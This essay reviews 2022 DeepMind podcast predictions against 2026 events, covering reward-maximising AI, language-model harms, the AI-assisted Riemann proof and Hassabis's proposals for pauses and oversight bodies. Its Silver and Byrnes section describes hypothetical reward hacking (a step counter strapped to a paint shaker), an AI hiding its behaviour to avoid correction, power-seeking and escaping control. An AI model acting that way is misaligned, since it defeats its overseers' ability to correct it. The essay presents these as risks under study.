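Silver's remark that almost any reward might do alarmed Kiely, because it sounded to him as if Silver "wasn't at all thinking about the risk from misaligned AI", meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) illustrates the danger with an example from Silver's paper, a kitchen robot that learns many skills to maximise cleanliness. The robot could also get rid of every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. One reader replied to Kiely that Silver's reasoning also applies to seeking power. Power helps with nearly any goal, so if almost any reward produces intelligence, almost any reward may also produce an AI that seeks power.

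On the most charitable reading, Silver was answering a scientific question. Hadsell had asked what could make intelligence emerge, and he replied that many rewards could, not that people should release an AI with any goal whatever. His examples were specialised tools, and he has since endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the problem remains, because his argument requires an environment rich enough to produce general abilities, and an AI that learned to sail in such an environment would be able to do much more than sail.

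By April 2025 Silver was proposing that a person state a broad goal, such as better health, and that the system translate it into measurements like resting heart rate and combine them into a reward. Fry objected that the lowest possible heart rate is zero. Silver answered that a person who began to feel uncomfortable would say so, and this feedback would change what the system optimised. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Silver and Sutton describe the scheme as optimisation on two levels, in which the AI maximises a reward and the user's satisfaction is used to adjust that reward. Kiely welcomed the change. The change is also a large concession to Hadsell, because it means that the reward for an AI that is supposed to serve people has to come from people.

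Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines an AI that is rewarded for the steps its user takes and straps the step counter to a paint shaker. Developers can correct this once they notice it, but he is more concerned that an AI sufficiently capable of planning would foresee the correction and hide what it was doing to avoid it. Silver's scheme provides feedback only after the AI acts, which would be too late if the AI had already escaped control.

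Byrnes is nearly certain that such an AI would be callous, but nobody can justify that much confidence about a kind of system that hasn't been built. His comparison with language models is harder to dismiss. He argues that they mostly behave decently because they learned to imitate people, most of whom are decent. A superlearner with no pre-training or imitation would lack that protection, so its good behaviour would depend entirely on the reward.

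### The harms Weidinger expected from language models

Laura Weidinger, a guest in episode 2, had studied more ordinary dangers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (December 2021), which she wrote with colleagues including fellow guests Geoffrey Irving and Lisa Anne Hendricks, lists 21 risks. It gives no dates or probabilities, but several of the risks can be checked against recent evidence.

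They warned that language models would state falsehoods, because a model learns which statements are likely, and likely statements are not always true. This happened, and much better models still do it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots before the American elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date.

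They also expected people to trust software too much when it talks like a person. Young people do confide in it. A third of the more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in a Gallup study had used AI as a companion, 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek a friend in a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether the chatbots did harm.

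The evidence is weakest on jobs. Weidinger and her colleagues thought language models might take over paid work such as answering customers' questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, which followed more than a decade of growth. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, but in the Philippines the industry association counted about 60,000 new jobs in contact centres and related firms in 2025.

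## The warning signs of AGI and the proposal to pause

Hassabis also told Fry that progress towards AGI would probably be "more incremental and then a threshold will be crossed", according to Kiely's excerpts from episode 9. Before the threshold he imagined a "middle zone" in which AI would start to feel "interesting and strange", and he said that no system had reached that zone by 2022. He was watching for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory "that ends up holding", and a problem that the AI had come up with and wanted to solve.

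He introduced the list by saying that the systems of 2022 had no "feeling of sentience or awareness", which mixed sentience with ability. An AI could produce a new theory without feeling anything, so his signs are evidence about ability but not about sentience.

Hassabis attached no dates or probabilities to the signs, so they can't be given a Brier score. They still matter because he proposed that developers might pause once the strange period began. For that to work, people have to recognise a sign when it appears, and it has to appear early enough for them to act.

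### Original ideas in mathematics

AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol in 2016, long before the interview, could loosely count as an original idea from AI. Hassabis presumably wanted more than that, and the mathematics of 2026 is a better test.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether the solutions could break down, with some tiny part of the fluid starting to flow infinitely fast. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that they can. Quanta Magazine noted that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after one by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Rumours were already spreading about where OpenAI's proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl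 of controversy*. The dispute makes the proof weaker evidence that the AI had an idea of its own, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a clearer case. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. This matters because the zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is never wrong by more than a constant times √*x* ln *x*.

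On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

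It is harder to say whose ideas they were. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he recalls first directing the search in a simpler setting, then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Marcus argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, and that if AGI had arrived, the process would not have needed a human guide.

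This is a good reason not to call Claude an AGI, but Hassabis's sign was only an original idea, and people often have those while working with someone else. Alpöge's employer sells Claude, which is a reason for caution about his account, but by crediting Claude he also shared the credit for the most famous proof in mathematics. If his account is right, AI has had at least one original idea.

The result is also strange, which makes it a very good example of Hassabis's "interesting and strange". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. It also cites a prediction by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

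### A new scientific theory

The Navier–Stokes result is a mathematical proof about a set of equations, so no experiment with real water could have refuted it. Hassabis was looking for a scientific theory, which makes claims about the world that could turn out to be false.

One example from biology came in October 2025, when Google and Yale University announced a result from C2S-Scale, a language model trained on gene activity in individual cells. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and picked out silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests, human cells treated with both silmitasertib and low-dose interferon displayed about 50% more of the protein fragments that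 immune cells recognise.

The prediction held, at least in cells in a dish. But it concerns one drug in one kind of cell, whereas a theory explains many observations and predicts others. It is hard to name a theory of that kind that AI had produced by December 2026.

Hassabis has since made this requirement more precise with his Einstein test, which dates to February 2026. An AI that knows only the science of 1901 has to rediscover what Einstein published in 1905. Examiners could mark the test quickly because they already know the right answers, whereas a truly new theory may need years of experiments. But the test would be difficult to run fairly, because developers would have to train a model from scratch on old texts. There are far fewer of those than modern models learn from, so the model might fail only because it had too little text to learn from.

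Hassabis now uses the Einstein test to decide whether an AI is AGI, whereas the signs he described to Fry in 2022 were things he expected to see on the way there. An AI that fails the test may therefore still be well inside the middle zone.

### A problem of the AI's own

Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize each for solving it and the Navier–Stokes problem. In both cases, people had chosen the question and publicized its importance. When Hassabis returned to Fry's podcast in August 2024, he said that nobody knew how to design a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis or invent Go, although AI could already beat everyone at the game. The proof of November 2026 does not meet that standard, because proving a conjecture is different from coming up with it.

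Producing new problems is easy. DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote large numbers of variations on a hard problem and practised on them. Finding a problem worth solving is harder. Anthropic describes a case that comes a little closer. Before Alpöge's proof, a member of staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to seriously attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but along the way it raised the proven minimum share of the zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, a result nobody had asked for. However, Claude had not posed a new problem, because mathematicians had been improving the same bound for decades.

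This sign is also a weak alarm because good problems take a long time to recognise. Mathematicians came to appreciate the Riemann hypothesis over generations, as more of number theory came to depend on it, and players needed centuries to find out how deep Go was. An AI could pose a great problem and people might not notice until well after AGI had arrived.

### Whether the signs came early enough

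Under his post in 2022, Kiely asked how sure Hassabis was that the signs would appear before AGI, or early enough to leave time for a pause. The Riemann proof suggests that Kiely was right to worry. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the proof the challenge "most often named in advance as a warning sign" and said that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Since even this sign came nine years earlier than forecast, people can't count on having time to prepare.

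How much time remains before AGI depends on whose date is right. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which would mean late 2028 or 2029. If OpenAI's Greg Brockman was right to announce the AGI era in September, the Riemann proof came more than two months after AGI had arrived and could not have served as a warning.

Hassabis seems to think that the strange period has begun. In a July 2026 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, he wrote that people would look back and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a popular term for a time when AI changes the world too quickly for anyone to foresee the results, so its foothills sound much like the middle zone.

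### What Hassabis proposed to do

Fry asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". Hassabis replied, "Potentially." He said that as AI neared the middle zone, the best thing might be to stop pushing its performance and analyse the systems "down to minute detail", and perhaps to prove things about their limits mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, and compared them to the superheroes in an *Avengers* film. He had told Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, that this work was more pressing than a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

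Hassabis said only that a pause might be best, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. No leading developer has stopped improving its models in the way he described, but that does not make his recommendation wrong. Readers can still ask whether it was practical and whether he stuck to it.

The mathematical part was very ambitious. To prove that an AI will never do something, researchers have to define the thing exactly and show that no input leads to it. They can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of only 100 tokens, so a proof would have to cover them all at once. Researchers can do this for small networks and simple properties, such as an output staying within a certain range, but "never harms anyone" is much harder to define. Earlier in the episode, Hassabis said that an AI would need something like a value system, and that defining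 words such as "happiness" would take help from philosophers and sociologists. Without those definitions, mathematicians have nothing precise to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has now been solved, but no leading model has the guarantees that Hassabis considered more pressing.

### From a pause to a coordinated slowdown

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. It later built Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT. The merger made Hassabis less likely to pause, since his job now included catching up with OpenAI.

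He had not dropped the idea entirely by 2024, when he told Fry that a "CERN for AI" was still the best path for the last few years before AGI. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory that many countries run together. A similar body for AI could remove much of the pressure to race by bringing the best researchers into one project.

By July 2026 Hassabis had a more detailed plan. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his proposal for an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said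 the heads of the other major laboratories agreed in broad terms and that he hoped the body would be operating "before year-end".

This conditional slowdown improves on the 2022 idea because the body would test for particular dangers rather than wait for AI to feel strange. It would also act on all developers together, so no company would fall behind by stopping alone. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports Hassabis's warning that a commercial and geopolitical race was making the risks worse.

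But a check 30 days before release comes late, because by then the developer has finished most of the training and may have been using the model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one. The plan is also milder than that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains.

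In September Amodei called on the industry to slow its releases without pausing them. Without committing Google to anything, Hassabis said the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), and Legg called the idea "worth considering" (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

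Hassabis then seemed to pull back. In the October interview that 程 summarises, he said it would be completely wrong to regulate something people did not yet fully understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than none. He may have meant laws rather than an industry body, which would make the two positions compatible. Even so, the remark fits poorly with what he told Fry in 2024, that regulating the most advanced systems might make sense in a couple of years.

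On 1 December, eleven days after the Riemann proof, Hassabis endorsed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that humanity might be nearing a point where AI could improve itself with little or no human instruction. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), he called for human oversight, safety standards that keep up with the technology and cooperation between governments. He did not call for a pause, although the time to consider one had come, according to his own description in 2022.

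### The objections of 2022

Kiely had also asked why anyone should wait. If the work was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis and AGI might be less than ten years away, mathematicians could start at once and would get some of it done even if the world's other great minds never joined them.

Waiting has some merit. Researchers can't analyse a system in detail until it exists, and much of what they learned about the models of 2022 might not have applied to later ones. Hassabis made a similar point about regulation in 2024, saying that rules written five years earlier would have covered a completely different technology. He also expected AI tools to help monitor later AI systems. Now that AI can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it may be able to help with proofs about AI too.

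Kiely's argument is still stronger. Starting early would not have prevented anyone from continuing later with better tools, and the definitions needed for such proofs do not depend on any particular model. The tools also speed up AI development. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can reliably test, including making AI better at building AI.

Another commenter under Kiely's post doubted that Hassabis could pause even if he wanted to. DeepMind had a safety committee that was supposed to control its most powerful technology, but the commenter suspected that it was a rubber stamp and predicted that Google would ignore it once serious money was at stake. The commenter compared this to WhatsApp's promise never to carry advertising, which did not last after Facebook bought the company. After the 2023 merger, the commenter added that there was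 "no sign" of the committee.

Events have mostly gone the way this commenter feared, and Hassabis, who proposed the pause, no longer runs the project that would have to stop. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the development of Gemini, and answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

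The prediction remains untested, because there is no public evidence that anyone at DeepMind tried to pause and that Google refused. The merger also gave Hassabis more power for three years, since he ran Google Brain's researchers as well as his own. Nolan describes his change of job as a move towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. As an adviser to the whole of Alphabet who does not have to meet Gemini's deadlines, Hassabis may find it easier to argue for caution, although he will have to persuade Pichai.

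### Hassabis's worries and hopes

When Fry asked what kept him awake at night, Hassabis said it was what people would do with AI "on the way to AGI". He was worried about human misuse but gave no date or particular crime, so this cannot be scored as a prediction. The worry has still proved relevant. In September 2026 the founding essay of the DeepMind Institute, which he directs with Legg and James Manyika, listed cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, alongside a possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves.

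Four years after telling Fry that society was not ready for AGI, he still thought the public was unprepared for how AGI might change the distribution of wealth and people's values. He may be right, but he has never said what a ready society would look like, so it is hard to imagine what would change his mind.

Hassabis hoped for cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's, help with the climate, a new source of renewable energy and, after those, "radical abundance". He called this a "very plausible end state". Some AI already contributes to medicine, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he was describing what would happen after AGI, so the fact that Alzheimer's still exists in 2026 is not evidence against him.
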